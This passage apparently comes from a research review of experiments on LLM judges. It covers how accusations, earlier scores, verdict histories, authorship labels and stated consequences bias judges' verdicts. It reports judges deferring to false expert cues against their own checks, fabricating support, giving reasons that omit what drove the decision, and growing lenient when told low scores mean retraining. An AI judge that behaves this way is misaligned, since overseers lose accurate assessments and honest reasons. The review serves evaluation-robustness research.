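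Whatever the merits of *Samia* as law, checking the wording alone would be a poor test for a judge's prompt. Changing "Model A" to "another agent" hides very little if the log shows only two agents. A developer would have to check whether the judge could still identify the accused from the rest of the prompt.

### Language models as jurors

In *LLMs as Jurors*, published in *Law and Human Behavior*, Sun, Zappalà and colleagues (2025) used language models to repeat an experiment that Fraser and colleagues had run with human mock jurors. They gave GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet an eight-page transcript of a fictional sexual assault trial. The 24 versions of the transcript varied the defendant's race and social status, the delay before the alleged victim reported the assault, and whether one person or five had made allegations. Each model judged each version 32 times, for a total of 2,304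 responses.

On average, the models put the probability of guilt at about 64%, slightly higher than the human jurors' 59%. But they returned guilty verdicts only 21% of the time, compared with 49% for the humans. Sun and colleagues take this to mean that the models required stronger proof to convict.

The number of allegations had by far the largest effect. The odds of a guilty verdict (the probability of conviction divided by the probability of acquittal) were about 18 times as high with five accusers as with one. Given the overall conviction rate, that works out to roughly 3% guilty verdicts with one accuser and just under 40% with five. The regression results imply that Claude 3.5 Sonnet hardly ever convicted, so nearly all the convictions came from the two OpenAI models.

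When there were more accusers, the models rated each one as more credible and were more likely to see a pattern in the defendant's behavior. Some increase is reasonable, because five people who accuse someone independently provide more evidence than one. Sun and colleagues treat the effect as a bias that models share with people, and courts often exclude other allegations because they fear this bias. But the experiment can't show how much of the increase was excessive, because the case was invented and had no correct verdict.

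Several accusers whose claims reach an LLM judge may not be independent. If five agents in a shared log blame A, each may have checked the timing result, or four may have read B's complaint and repeated it. Sun and colleagues didn't test repeated claims of that kind. Repetition alone added nothing in Brown and colleagues' experiment, so the number of apparent sources may matter more, though the tasks and models differ too much to be sure.

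Wu (2026), in *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, studied how a defendant's statement affects the verdicts of language-model jurors. JuryBench, the paper's dataset, contains 500 invented and deliberately controversial criminal cases, which GPT-5.4 wrote and a practicing lawyer reviewed. Twenty models played twelve jurors with different backgrounds and political views. They judged two versions of the defendant in each case, with and without a courtroom statement of about fifteen sentences. Wu scored each verdict from 0 for not guilty to 15 for the most serious crimes.

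After the defendant's statement, the severity of the verdict stayed the same in 68% to 86% of decisions, depending on the model. Fifteen of the twenty models became harsher on average. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, gave a more severe verdict in 13.7% of decisions and a less severe one in 7.9%. Some of the simulated jurors treated remorse as an admission of guilt, or said that the statement was inconsistent with the evidence.

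Some of these changes are probably random, since Wu compared only one decision with the statement and one without it for each case. Gemini 3.1 Pro became more lenient in 7.4% of cases and harsher in 7.0%, which is about what chance alone could produce.

The high share of unchanged verdicts also doesn't show that the models would resist an accusation. The statement came from the defendant, and jurors may discount it because a defendant has an obvious reason to want an acquittal. An accusation from a reviewer with no apparent stake in the verdict could have more influence. JuryBench is more relevant to whether an accused model could help its case by replying, and its results suggest that a reply can easily hurt it.

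Sun and colleagues suggest that models might handle inadmissible evidence better than human jurors do, but they didn't test this. Neither they nor Wu compared model jurors who had been told to ignore evidence with model jurors who hadn't. Sandberg and colleagues' second experiment would be easy to adapt for this comparison. A model could be given the same transcript in four versions: without the inadmissible evidence, with it, with it and the judge's instruction, and with the full package of measures.

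### Where the parallel breaks down

A juror can't unhear testimony. Engel and colleagues describe the strictest remedy as a mistrial, followed by a new trial with a judge and jury who never heard the evidence. That is expensive, and witnesses may have to testify again, so courts have a strong reason to rely on instructions to disregard the evidence instead. With a language model, a new trial can cost no more than another call. The models in Sun and colleagues' study kept nothing from earlier queries. A developer who doubts that C can ignore B's note can run C again without it.

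Wistrich and colleagues recommend that a judge who has supervised settlement talks not decide the facts of the same case. They also favor jury trials, because a judge can keep inadmissible information from jurors but can't avoid seeing it. An LLM judge that has to disregard an accusation it has read is in the same position as a judge sitting without a jury.

A new call keeps the accusation from C only if the rest of the material doesn't reveal it. Suppose A has already replied to B, and A's report now includes the sentence "The timing result was not falsified." Even if B's note were deleted, C could infer the accusation from this denial, much as the jurors in *Gray* could guess the missing name.

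Leaving the accusation out can also make verdicts less accurate. Courts accept this when they exclude reliable evidence to protect a privilege or discourage police misconduct, but a developer usually has no such reason to give up a useful warning.

Rerunning a model also allows a better experiment. A person can't hear the same trial for the first time twice, so psychologists must compare different groups of jurors and learn only how the groups differ on average. Repeated runs of C can show the effect of B's note on a single report.

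## Experiments with judges that only read text

Many LLM judges have no tools, so they can check a claim about the work only against the prompt and what they learned in training. These judges are easy to experiment on, because a researcher can change one line of the prompt and repeat the call hundreds of times. So far the experiments have mostly used cues milder than an accusation, such as a low earlier score, a series of earlier rejections, a label describing an answer's author, or a sentence about what will happen to the assessed model.

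### A low earlier score

When a judge sends a draft back for revision, the old score may still be in the prompt when the new draft arrives. Kapetanovic and colleagues tested whether it affects the new score. They set 20 tasks, five each in summarization, code review, creative writing and factual questions, and had GPT-5.2 write one competent but unexceptional answer to each. The answers never changed. The judges marked them from 0 to 5 with three versions of the prompt:

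- the task, the answer and the rubric
- the same material with a note that the answer was a revision
- the same material with that note, an attempt number and an earlier score

The earlier score was a random number below the 4.0 needed for acceptance, but the prompt presented it as genuine. Eight models judged every answer 100 times with each version at each of four temperatures. The table shows how their verdicts changed from the first version to the third.

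| Judge | Change in mean score | 95% interval | Change in acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.71 | −1.14 to −0.25 | −22.29 points |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −0.46 to −0.36 | −14.40 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −0.33 to −0.22 | −4.40 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.25 | −0.30 to −0.21 | −3.06 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.23 | −0.32 to −0.15 | −8.91 points |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.07 | −0.13 to −0.00 | −5.74 points |
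| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.03 | −0.05 to −0.00 | +0.13 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.01 | −0.05 to +0.04 | +4.19 points |

Seven of the eight judges gave lower scores, although the drop was tiny for Gemma and the largest Llama. The two increases in acceptance are within the margin of error. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most affected on average, but its wide interval means the effect varied a lot from one text to another. Among the three Llama models, the smallest model's scores changed most and the middle one's least, so larger models weren't reliably less affected. Changing the temperature made no clear difference.

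The effect was weak for code review, where the average drop across the judges was 0.05 points, compared with 0.28 for creative writing, 0.32 for summarization and 0.34 for factual questions. Perhaps code gives a judge better evidence for its own verdict. But there were only five code-review texts, and the judges differed more on them than on the other kinds of text.

Scores could also have fallen simply because many answers started near the top of the scale, with little room to rise. Kapetanovic and colleagues checked this using the 60 combinations of judge and task where the average score without the extra lines was at least 3.0 and below 4.5. Scores still fell in 50 of them, and the average change across all 60 was a drop of 0.23 points.

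### Whether the size of the score matters

On one creative-writing task, GPT-4.1 gave an average score of 5.00 with the plain prompt, 4.80 when the prompt called the answer a revision, and 4.36 when it also included an earlier score. With an earlier score in the prompt, the probability that the model assigned to a "5" just before writing its score fell from 93% to almost zero, and "4" became nearly certain. It made practically no difference whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9, although a judge that treated that score as evidence should react more strongly to a 1.0.

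This suggests that the presence of a low score matters more than its size, but the evidence is thin. Kapetanovic and colleagues chose this task because it showed a strong effect. Of the three Llama models they tested the same way, only the smallest partly repeated the pattern, and the other two hardly reacted to the earlier score. Even GPT-4.1 behaved differently on a summary of relativity, where its score fell by about 0.27 for each point taken off the earlier score. It gave this summary 4.25 with the plain prompt. The fitted line implies a score of about 4.2 after an earlier 3.9, which is almost the same as with the plain prompt, and about 3.4 after an earlier 1.0.

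The experiment also never used a high earlier score, so it can't distinguish anchoring, in which the judge moves its score towards the earlier one, from a general strictness triggered by a prompt that suggests an answer has already failed.

A low score resembles an accusation because both imply that somebody found fault. But unlike B's note about line 12 of the log, a score gives the judge nothing specific to check. The prompt also didn't include the source of the score, which could have been a person, another model or the judge itself.

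### Labels in the compliance system

The same team's experiment with messaging campaigns is closer to an accusation because an earlier label can mark a message as breaking the rules. GPT-4.1 made 48% fewer corrections when it was shown the smaller model's wrong labels. Calling the case a revision without showing the label did not reduce corrections. Even when GPT-4.1 couldn't see the earlier label, it chose the same wrong one for 65.8% of the mislabeled messages, compared with 81.5% when it could.

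A second test used 219 messages that the earlier model had classified correctly. For each message the researchers picked one of the two wrong labels at random and presented it as the earlier verdict. GPT-4.1 had been right about 167 of the messages without a label. It switched to the false label on 17 of these, or 10.18%, and its overall accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5%. Some switches might be chance, but agreement with the false labels rose from 25 messages to 41 overall, so random switches in both directions can't explain most of the change. (A written warning to disregard the metadata helped with these labels, though not with the numerical scores.)

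However, most of the false labels were probably too lenient. Of the 219 messages, 119 were drifting from their declared purpose, 100 contained prohibited content, and none was compliant. If drifting is less serious than prohibited, a false label was too harsh only when it called a drifting message "prohibited". Random assignment would produce about 60 such labels, and the other 160 or so would be too lenient. The 10.18% therefore mainly shows how often GPT-4.1 followed a label that was too lenient, and the published results don't give a separate rate for false accusations.

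### A history of negative verdicts

Temkit studied a less direct influence, in which the judge sees earlier verdicts on other items that appear to be its own. The judges answered yes or no to whether code was ready for use, whether a forum comment was appropriate, and whether a meal was healthy. They saw each of 63 test items either alone or after 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier exchanges, in which the answers were 90% "no", 90% "yes", or evenly split. Temkit wrote these histories in advance with correct answers, so a mostly negative history of code reviews consisted mainly of correct rejections of bad code.

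With a history in the prompt, the judge's most common answer changed in 15.3% of the combinations of model, item and history. The rate was 29% for code, 11% for comments and 6% for meals. Code review was the most affected task, the opposite of the result with earlier scores. Temkit suggests that "production-ready" is a vaguer standard than those used for the other two tasks. Five people who sorted the test items into clear and ambiguous cases also agreed least about the code.

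Verdicts shifted more on items the judge was already uncertain about. The underlying probabilities also moved more on these items, so the effect wasn't only due to small pushes flipping close calls. On Temkit's measure, the average shift was 13.5 points for the most uncertain items and 4.1 points for items that had received the same answer in every run without a history. Temkit attributes this to context having more influence when the judge's own evidence is weak. If accusations have the same effect, that would be a problem, because developers are most likely to ask for a second opinion on close cases.

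### Negative histories and the direction of the shift

Temkit concludes that negative histories influence judges more than positive ones do, and that negative histories make judges more likely to answer "no". The published figures support the first claim but seem to contradict the second.

The bias score in *AMEL* is the change in how often a judge gives the most common answer in its history, so a positive score means that the judge gave that answer more often. For evenly split histories, the score tracks the answer "no". The average size of the change, ignoring direction, was 16.9 points after mostly negative histories and 11.1 after mostly positive ones, a ratio of 1.52. With direction included, the average was +5.3 after mostly positive histories, −11.3 after mostly negative ones and −10.1 after evenly split ones.

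By that definition, a run of rejections made the judges answer "no" 11.3 points less often than with no history. They also answered "no" less often after mostly negative histories than after mostly positive ones. Temkit interprets the negative sign as a move towards "no", but other results in the paper fit the definition better. Temkit also measured the probability of a "yes" directly, and it rose in both models tested after every kind of history. In one set of examples, GPT-4.1 Nano rejected five contentious comments in all ten runs without a history, but approved all five in every run with a mostly negative history. The overall average of about five points is also hard to interpret because it combines changes in "yes" answers with changes in "no" answers.

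One plausible explanation is contrast, in which a mediocre program looks good after a series of dreadful ones. Temkit's design can't separate this from the effect of the verdicts themselves, because bad programs always came with negative verdicts.

In *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave models a written policy, a customer's request, and three past cases, then separately varied the facts of those cases and the decisions recorded for them. In the main experiment, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash decided 65 borderline requests under paraphrases of real policies, such as the refund rules of the game shop Steam. The past cases were near-copies of the request. Changing their recorded decisions from "deny" to "approve" raised approval of the new request by 41.7 points. When the researchers removed the recorded decisions, the model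 approved the new request 26.2 points less often when shown cases that deserved approval than when shown cases that deserved denial.

So a recorded rejection can make a judge harsher, while the poor case that was rejected makes the judge more lenient by contrast. In Temkit's histories these effects would oppose each other, and the contrast effect may have been stronger. The models in the request experiment were applying rules to customers, not assessing another model's work. The researchers also picked requests on which DeepSeek's decisions had varied, which probably made the effects larger.

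The resemblance between cases also mattered. In a separate run, changing the recorded decisions moved approval by 43 points when the past cases were near-copies of the request, but by only 9 when they were near-copies of a different request. An accusation is about the item the judge is assessing, so the effect of a verdict on another item, as in *AMEL*, may be a poor guide to how strongly an accusation would affect the judge.

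### Why five earlier verdicts act like fifty

Temkit's explanation is that a judge quickly recognizes the pattern in a history, and further examples then add nothing. To test whether position mattered, Temkit placed five mostly negative exchanges at the start, at the end or throughout a history of fifty, with the other 45 evenly split. The average bias score was between −36 and −39 points in all three arrangements.

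But those five exchanges may have had very little effect. On the same code-review items, an evenly split history of fifty exchanges produced shifts of −30 points in GPT-4.1 Nano and −45 in Llama 3.2 3B, about the same on average. Fifty general-knowledge questions and answers produced much smaller shifts, of −5 and −18. The judges seem to react mainly to being in the middle of a series of assessments, and five exchanges are enough to make a series.

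Temkit did not test histories shorter than five exchanges, so the effect may already be complete after a single exchange. The levelling-off also did not occur in every model. In Llama, the probability of a "yes" kept rising between five and fifty exchanges, by another 4 points after mostly negative histories and 13 after mostly positive ones. The size of the overall effect is also somewhat uncertain, because Temkit's program couldn't extract a clear answer from about 7% of the responses. If all of those responses had gone against the effect, it would have almost disappeared.

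These results don't show how a judge would respond to fifty accusations against A compared with five, because the verdicts in the histories were on unrelated work and apparently came from the judge itself.

### Whether the stated reasons reveal the influence

A developer could catch some contamination by reading the judge's reasons, if those reasons mention what influenced the judge. Marioriyad and colleagues tested whether they do by showing six judges 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of stories, and swapping invented labels on the texts in each pair.

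The most relevant experiments here tested labels for who wrote a text. Judges preferred texts labeled as human-written over texts labeled as model-written. Swapping the labels changed how often GPT-4o chose the first text by 6 percentage points for factual answers and 16 for stories. For Gemma-3-27B, the change for stories was 45 points. The judges mentioned these labels in at most 2% of their explanations, and usually in none. When one factual answer was labeled as coming from an expert and the other from an unknown source, GPT-4o's choices shifted by 18 points, and it never mentioned the label.

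Other labels had larger effects. Claude 3 Haiku's choices shifted by 71 points towards stories supposedly written in 2025 rather than 1950, and none of its reasons mentioned the date. Qwen3-235B mentioned the authors' education in 76% of its reasons when judging factual answers, but in only 13% when judging stories, where swapping the education labels shifted its choices by 74 points.

When a judge mentions a label, that doesn't show that the label affected its choice either. Qwen3 mentioned the author's ethnicity in 46% of its reasons for factual answers, although swapping those labels changed its choices by only 3 points. A developer who searched those reasons for bias could have greatly overestimated it.

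*Faithful or Fabricated?* defines rationalization bias as systematically giving plausible reasons that leave out what determined the decision. It proposes testing both the reasons and the verdict by changing an irrelevant cue and checking whether either changes.

The format of the experiment may have made judges less likely to mention the labels. Marioriyad and colleagues' prompt asked for the choice first and a brief explanation second, so a judge that followed that order chose before giving any reasons. The labels also described the texts' authors, whereas an accusation makes a claim about the work itself. This gives a judge more reason to discuss an accusation, so a mention of it would be even weaker evidence that it changed the verdict.

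### When the judge knows the consequences

Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Context Over Content*, had three judges label 1,520 responses as safe or unsafe. In some runs, the system prompt included a warning that models with consistently low scores would be retrained or permanently withdrawn. In others, it included a promise that high-scoring models would reach millions of users. The researchers looked for acknowledgement of these consequences in the text a reasoning model writes before it answers.

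The judges became slightly more lenient when the prompt said that low scores would harm the assessed model. The paper reports average drops of 2.2 to 3.5 percentage points in the share of responses labeled unsafe, depending on the judge and the warning. Its detailed results for the two safety benchmarks give smaller average drops, from 0.3 to 2.6 points. Of the 72 comparisons on those benchmarks, 46 showed more leniency, 16 showed more strictness and 10 showed no change.

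The largest drop on those benchmarks was 9.8 points, from 33.1% to 23.3%, when a version of DeepSeek-R1 judged subtly harmful responses. The prompt in that case promised wider deployment, which should if anything have made a judge more careful. When the prompt threatened permanent withdrawal, the same judge's drop on the same responses was 2.3 points. The judges were therefore probably not trying to spare the assessed model. The comparison prompt contained only a generic line about being a helpful assistant, while the other three versions added a paragraph headed "important context". Without a neutral paragraph of the same length, we can't tell how much of the leniency came from the stated consequences.

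These prompts contain no claim that the work is faulty, so they aren't accusations. But a real judge might see an accusation against A together with a statement that a failing grade will end A's deployment. If both effects are real, they would shift the verdict in opposite directions, and an unchanged verdict wouldn't show that the judge had ignored either one.

Gupta and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1 never acknowledged the stated consequences in 4,560 judgements. They searched its reasoning for phrases associated with retraining, withdrawal, deployment or high stakes. Zero matches is suspiciously low, because the search terms included ordinary words such as "consequence", "production" and "permanently". A model discussing thousands of responses, many of them about dangerous activities, would probably use at least one of those words by chance. The search may not have worked as intended.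 Reading a sample of the reasoning by hand would be a simple way to check.

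## Experiments with judges that can check the facts

A text-only judge that reads "Model A falsified the timing result" has little evidence to check the claim against, but an agentic judge can use tools to rerun the timing test. In *AJ-Bench*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models judge agents' work on web research, databases, files and office software. Tools raised the judges' F1 score by 0.13 on average, but only to 0.72. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a judge passes failed work or fails good work.) A judge that can look up the answer should also have less reason to rely on an accusation, and Brown and colleagues tested this.

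### The set-up

The four judges were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. The last two are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Each judge received an agent's full trajectory and tools for inspecting the result, and had to investigate before deciding whether the agent had completed its task. The work came from five datasets:

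- AJ-Bench Postgres, where agents changed the contents of a database
- AJ-Bench Filesystem, where they organized files and folders
- AJ-Bench Deep Search, where they answered research questions from the web
- Terminal-Bench 2.0, where they worked through a command line
- SWE-Bench Verified, where they repaired bugs in real software

Each judge assessed every item three times without a cue, and its majority answer counted as its uncued verdict. It then assessed the item three more times with a cue in the system prompt, which was a claim that contradicted this verdict, whether or not the claim was true. If the judge had passed the work, the cue was that a domain expert had reviewed the trajectory and "determined with confidence" that the agent had left some requirements unmet. If the judge had failed the work, the cue was that the expert had found that the agent met them all.

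The correct answers came from outside the judge. The paper attributes them all to automatic checkers, but according to Shi and colleagues, human annotators graded the Deep Search answers against a rubric.

### How many correct verdicts changed

The table gives the harmful flip rates. The last row pools the items from all five datasets.

| Dataset | Opus 4.7 | Sonnet 4.6 | Qwen3-235B | GPT-OSS-120B |
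|---|---|---|---|---|
| AJ-Bench Postgres | 48% | 26% | 77% | 48% |
| AJ-Bench Filesystem | 40% | 10% | 57% | 29% |
| AJ-Bench Deep Search | 36% | 27% | 14% | 6% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 39% | 18% | 33% | 14% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 37% | 3% | 12% | 36% |
| All items | 38% | 11% | 24% | 28% |

The paper's headline figure of "up to 40%" matches Opus 4.7's average across the five datasets. Some individual results are higher, but the highest, 77%, is only 36 of 47 verdicts. Each judge gave about 400 correct verdicts on SWE-Bench Verified, so the rates for that dataset are much more precise.

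Opus 4.7 was the most accurate judge without the cue, at 76.3%, and also the most easily swayed by it. The other three were only slightly less accurate (the lowest was GPT-OSS at 70.5%), so a judge's accuracy without the cue does little to predict how it will respond to an accusation.

Brown and colleagues suggest that judges change their verdicts less often when a test can settle the question, as in SWE-Bench Verified. That would fit the weaker effect of accusations on code review in text-only judging. But Opus and GPT-OSS reversed more than a third of their correct verdicts on SWE-Bench Verified. Sonnet reversed only 3%, but this may be because Sonnet 4.6 had produced the work being judged there, as it had in Terminal-Bench, and models tend to favor their own output.

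The judges had tools whether or not they were given the cue, so the experiment shows that tools don't eliminate the effect, but it can't show whether they reduce it. Testing that would have required giving the same cue to the same judges without tools.

### How much could be chance

The design has no second batch of uncued runs, so some of the flips may be ordinary inconsistency. In *Trusting the Tool*, a study of models that audit code, Liu and Gao (2026) found that flip rates counted from a model's own baseline verdict mostly reflected regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusual result to be followed by a more typical one. Prompt changes that kept the content the same produced similar flip rates.

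A weaker cue gives a rough limit on how many flips chance could explain. It replaced the confident expert's statement with an offhand remark from someone who claimed no authority, had "only skimmed this quickly" and thought the agent might not have finished. Averaged over the twenty combinations of judge and dataset, this hedged cue flipped 11% of correct verdicts, compared with 31% for the expert cue.

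The hedged cue also contradicted the judge's verdict every time, so its 11% includes any flips that would have happened anyway. Unless the hedged cue made the judges steadier, chance accounts for at most 11 of the expert cue's 31 points, and the other 20 or so must come from the stronger wording. The paper treats the 11% as proof that even a hedged remark moves a judge, but without a second uncued batch for comparison, much of it could be chance.

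### A cue that always disagrees

The cue contradicted the judge's own verdict, so it was true only when the judge had been wrong. For Opus, the supposed expert was therefore right about 24% of the time, which would be very poor accuracy for a real reviewer.

All four judges followed the cue more often when it was true. Opus corrected 65% of its wrong verdicts and reversed 38% of its correct ones, while Sonnet corrected 33% and reversed 11%. The judges may be partly able to tell true cues from false ones, or wrong verdicts may just be less stable to begin with. Across all four judges, about a third of the corrections came from a decisive new check. In one case, an agent had claimed that a film was on a director's published list, but the web page with the list was blocked. The judge assumed the claim was plausible when it had no cue, but when cued it found an archived copy of the page and saw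 that the film wasn't on the list.

Opus still ended up less accurate with the cue, at 62.3%, because it had many more correct verdicts to lose. A real reviewer would agree with the judge much of the time and do less damage. Suppose a reviewer is right with probability q, regardless of whether the judge is right, and that agreement changes nothing. The notes then make no difference to accuracy when the expected gains equal the expected losses:

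q × helpful flips = (1 − q) × harmful flips

Opus made 287 harmful flips and 150 helpful ones, so it breaks even at q = 287 ÷ 437, or about 66%. Sonnet made 78 harmful flips and 81 helpful ones, so it breaks even at 49%. On these assumptions, a reviewer who is right 60% of the time would improve Sonnet's verdicts and worsen Opus's.

### The judge that counted all 200 rows

In the paper's main example, from the Postgres dataset, an agent had to add 200 customer records to an existing database. The uncued judge counted the new rows, checked their ID numbers and two fields with required values, and looked up several customers. It passed the work with a stated confidence of 0.99.

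The cued judge ran the same checks and called the evidence from the database clear. It then made three more queries to try to reconcile this with the expert's claim, and again found all 200 rows in order. It still failed the work, with a confidence of 0.7, and wrote that it deferred to "the expert's judgment".

This is over-trust, in which a judge reaches the right conclusion from its own checks and then reverses it to match the cue. The judge's output also gave the reason for the reversal. By contrast, the text-only judges that Marioriyad and colleagues tested almost never mentioned labels describing who had written an answer. One example can't show how often agentic judges disclose the reason for a reversal.

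We can use Bayes' rule to estimate how much trust this reversal required. If we take the stated confidences as probabilities, the odds that the agent had succeeded fell from 99 to 1 down to 3 to 7, a factor of 231. To justify that drop, the expert would have to be 231 times as likely to report a failure when the work had failed as when it was sound. Even an expert who caught every failure could wrongly condemn only about one sound job in 231. Models' stated confidences aren't careful probabilities, and these came from separate runs, but nothing in the note supports that much trust, since it contains no example of a missing or incorrect row.

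(The cue in this example was also blunter than the standard one. It said that an expert had independently verified that the agent "DEFINITELY did NOT succeed".)

### Wording and position

To find out what makes a cue effective, Brown and colleagues used the error-list experiment described earlier and measured the share of blank boxes that Sonnet 4.6 filled once the cue was present.

Telling Sonnet that there were errors had roughly two to three times the effect of asking it to check. A flat statement led to 65% of the blanks being filled, compared with 46% for an instruction to treat the errors as already found. Sonnet therefore reacted more to a claim than to an instruction.

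Confidently worded notes also had more effect. Among notes credited to an automated checker, those that said "definitely" filled 62% of the blanks, compared with 41% for "likely", 35% for "appearing to" and 22% for "possibly". This is partly sensible, because a judge should give a hedged claim less weight, but a model can write "definitely" in an accusation however weak its evidence is.

The main experiment put the cue in the system prompt, the strongest of the positions compared earlier. The weakest arrangement, at 34%, spread the claim over five assistant turns. The researchers didn't test the claim in a tool result, which is where an agentic judge would find a complaint that model B had left in a shared folder.

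### An accusation credited to another model

The comparison of sources is the most direct evidence on accusations from models. The table gives the results for all five.

| Claimed source | Verb in the note | Blanks filled |
|---|---|---|
| Domain expert | "pre-tagged" | 79.8% |
| Reviewer | "pre-tagged" | 68.5% |
| None given | "pre-tagged" | 61.9% |
| Automated checker | "pre-tagged" | 53.5% |
| Earlier LLM judge | "previously identified" | 38.1% |

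Even the LLM judge's influence was substantial. The lists had seven or nine errors, depending on the dataset. If Sonnet would have marked two of seven errors on its own, a 38% effect means it marked about two more because an earlier model had supposedly found them.

The expert and the checker were described with the same verb, so the 26-point gap between them is good evidence that Sonnet trusts a human expert more than a machine. The gap between the checker and the LLM judge is less certain because the verb also changed, as mentioned earlier, and wording alone can have an effect of that size. A domain expert who had "pre-tagged" the errors filled 80% of the blanks, while a senior expert who had "pre-screened" the trajectory filled 65%.

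Sonnet also received the LLM judge's claim secondhand, in a note that began "Note from reviewer" and attributed the finding to an earlier model. A reviewer who repeats a finding may seem to endorse it, so the same words from model B itself might have had less effect.

An accusation with no stated source affected Sonnet's verdicts more than one credited to either kind of machine. When Marioriyad and colleagues instead put source labels on the answers being judged, judges ranked experts first, then humans, then language models, and unknown sources last. The label "unknown" may act as a warning, while an accusation without a source could look like it comes from whoever wrote the system prompt. If so, deleting model B's name from its accusation could increase its effect on the judge.

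All of these figures come from one judge marking lists of errors. In the pass-or-fail experiment, the cue was never presented as coming from a model, so no harmful flip rate is available for accusations that the judge believes came from another model.

### Claims of failure and claims of success

Severity cues harmed the judge's verdicts more than leniency cues did on four of the five datasets. The first column below covers successful work that the judge had passed without a cue, and the second covers unsuccessful work that it had failed without one.

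| Dataset | Flipped by a severity cue | Flipped by a leniency cue |
|---|---|---|
| AJ-Bench Postgres | 61% | 34% |
| AJ-Bench Filesystem | 50% | 18% |
| AJ-Bench Deep Search | 53% | 14% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 28% | 5% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 21% | 36% |

An accusation was more likely to make a judge reject good work than praise was to make it approve bad work. All four judges showed this pattern when SWE-Bench Verified was excluded. With it included, Sonnet was about equally affected by accusations and praise, and Qwen was slightly more affected by praise.

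Brown and colleagues suggest two reasons for the exception. Models may have seen this widely used benchmark during training, and the trajectories often contain tests the agent had already passed, which might make a claim of failure harder to believe. Chance could also contribute to the asymmetry, since a judge's correct passes may be more or less stable than its correct fails.

Liu and Gao found the opposite asymmetry. They gave models C and C++ functions together with notes from static analysis, in which a program examines code without running it. Some notes claimed that a missing safety check existed (a false assurance), and others claimed that an existing check was missing (a false alarm). They compared the effects of these notes with those of true notes about the same operations. False assurances lowered the share of vulnerable functions that deepseek-chat caught from 75% to 64%. False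 alarms raised the share of repaired functions that it cleared from 67% to 79%, because the model looked for the check and found it. False alarms did not significantly lower accuracy in any of the eleven model configurations.

These models had no tools, but the code in the prompt was enough to refute the notes. In its answers, deepseek-chat disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances. When asked in a separate prompt to verify each claim, it refuted 79% of the false alarms and 76% of the false assurances. So it could refute most of the false assurances, but usually didn't check them.

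The difference in detail may explain why the two studies disagree. A judge told that "the check before this access is missing" knows where to look and can clear the code by finding the check there. A claim that some requirements are unmet can't be refuted by checking one place, because the judge would have to verify every requirement and might still wonder what the expert had seen. Neither study tested this explanation directly. If it is right, model B's claim about line 12 of the log would be less dangerous to an innocent model A than an accusation of falsification with no details, as long as model C can open the log.

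Bare labels seem to shift models in both directions. Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, told eight text-only models that an earlier analysis had found a piece of code safe or vulnerable. The models' average susceptibility to this cue was 23.5%. The cue changed how willing they were to call code vulnerable, but not how well they could tell it from safe code. Some switched to "vulnerable" without finding the actual flaw.

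### Three ways to reach the wrong verdict

Brown and colleagues sorted the harmful flips into three types. One is over-trust, as in the database example.

Another problem is fabricated support, which the paper calls hallucination. An agent had to sort nine files into folders by size, and the cued judge confirmed that all nine were in the right place. The judge then failed the work, speculating that the real checker would look in a different folder, although its own commands had shown that it was in the folder being assessed.

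The third type is stopping early. One task required an analysis of a company database of about 300,000 employees, but the agent made up a table with 12 rows and analyzed that instead. The uncued judge made 30 tool calls, counted the rows in the real tables, and scored the work 25 out of 100 for completeness. The cued judge, which had read that the work was complete, made 11 calls. It noticed that the data looked like a sample but called this a minor concern and gave the work 95.

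A panel of three models read the cued run, an uncued run and the correct answer, then classified each flip by majority vote. Over-trust accounted for 67% of Sonnet's harmful flips and 75% of Opus's. The open-weight judges' harmful flips were split more evenly among the three types. These figures also cover judgements without an answer key, such as the quality of the agent's reasoning. In this part, the paper sometimes calls the Opus judge 4.6 rather than 4.7.

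Three people classified 97 flips from the pass-or-fail task without seeing the panel's labels. By majority vote, they labeled 73% over-trust, 18% stopping early and 9% fabrication. The panel's labels matched theirs 74% of the time, but the panel labeled 26 flips fabrication, while the people labeled only 9. One of the panel's three members, DeepSeek-R1, did no better than chance. The human labels support the finding that over-trust is the most common failure, but they suggest that the panel overcounted fabrications.

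Over-trust also includes cases where the judge read the same evidence more harshly but never said that it was deferring. In one of these, an agent had called a Chinese fiddle a *huqin* when the museum called it an *erhu*, which is one kind of huqin. The uncued judge accepted this, and the cued judge counted it as an error. But one of the three uncued runs had also failed the work, so the reversal may have had nothing to do with the cue. The panel had to assign every flip to one of the three types, none of which was chance.

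### Why more checking didn't protect the Claude judges

The researchers expected judges that investigated longer to resist the cue better. Among the open-weight judges, longer runs did have fewer harmful flips (correlations of −0.27 for GPT-OSS and −0.12 for Qwen), but among the Claude judges they had more (+0.21 for Opus and +0.23 for Sonnet).

The failure types may explain this. More queries help a judge that goes wrong by stopping early, because the next one may turn up the evidence it needs, but they don't help a judge that defers even after finding the evidence. The database judge had already confirmed all 200 rows before its last three queries.

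But the researchers didn't control how long each run was, so the investigation may not have caused the flips. Hard items probably need more checking and also produce less stable verdicts. A conflict between the expert and the database may also lead a judge to make extra queries, as happened in the example. The correlations are weak in any case, and the strongest accounts for about 7% of the variation in whether a verdict flipped.

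Search agents can also fail either to find evidence or to use it. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, had models answer questions by searching small collections of invented documents, sometimes after a user had suggested a wrong answer. The suggestion lowered the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by 42 percentage points, and the model found evidence against the suggestion 41 points less often. GLM-5, from the Chinese company Z.AI, found that evidence just as often with the suggestion as without it, yet its accuracy fell by 21 points. Some instructions made agents open more of the contrary evidence without making their answers more accurate.

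Sonnet 4.6 lost no accuracy in that experiment. The agents answered questions rather than judging anyone's work, so the comparison is only rough, but Sonnet may be more likely to reject a user's guess than a verdict credited to an expert.

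## Experiments in which the accuser takes part in the exchange

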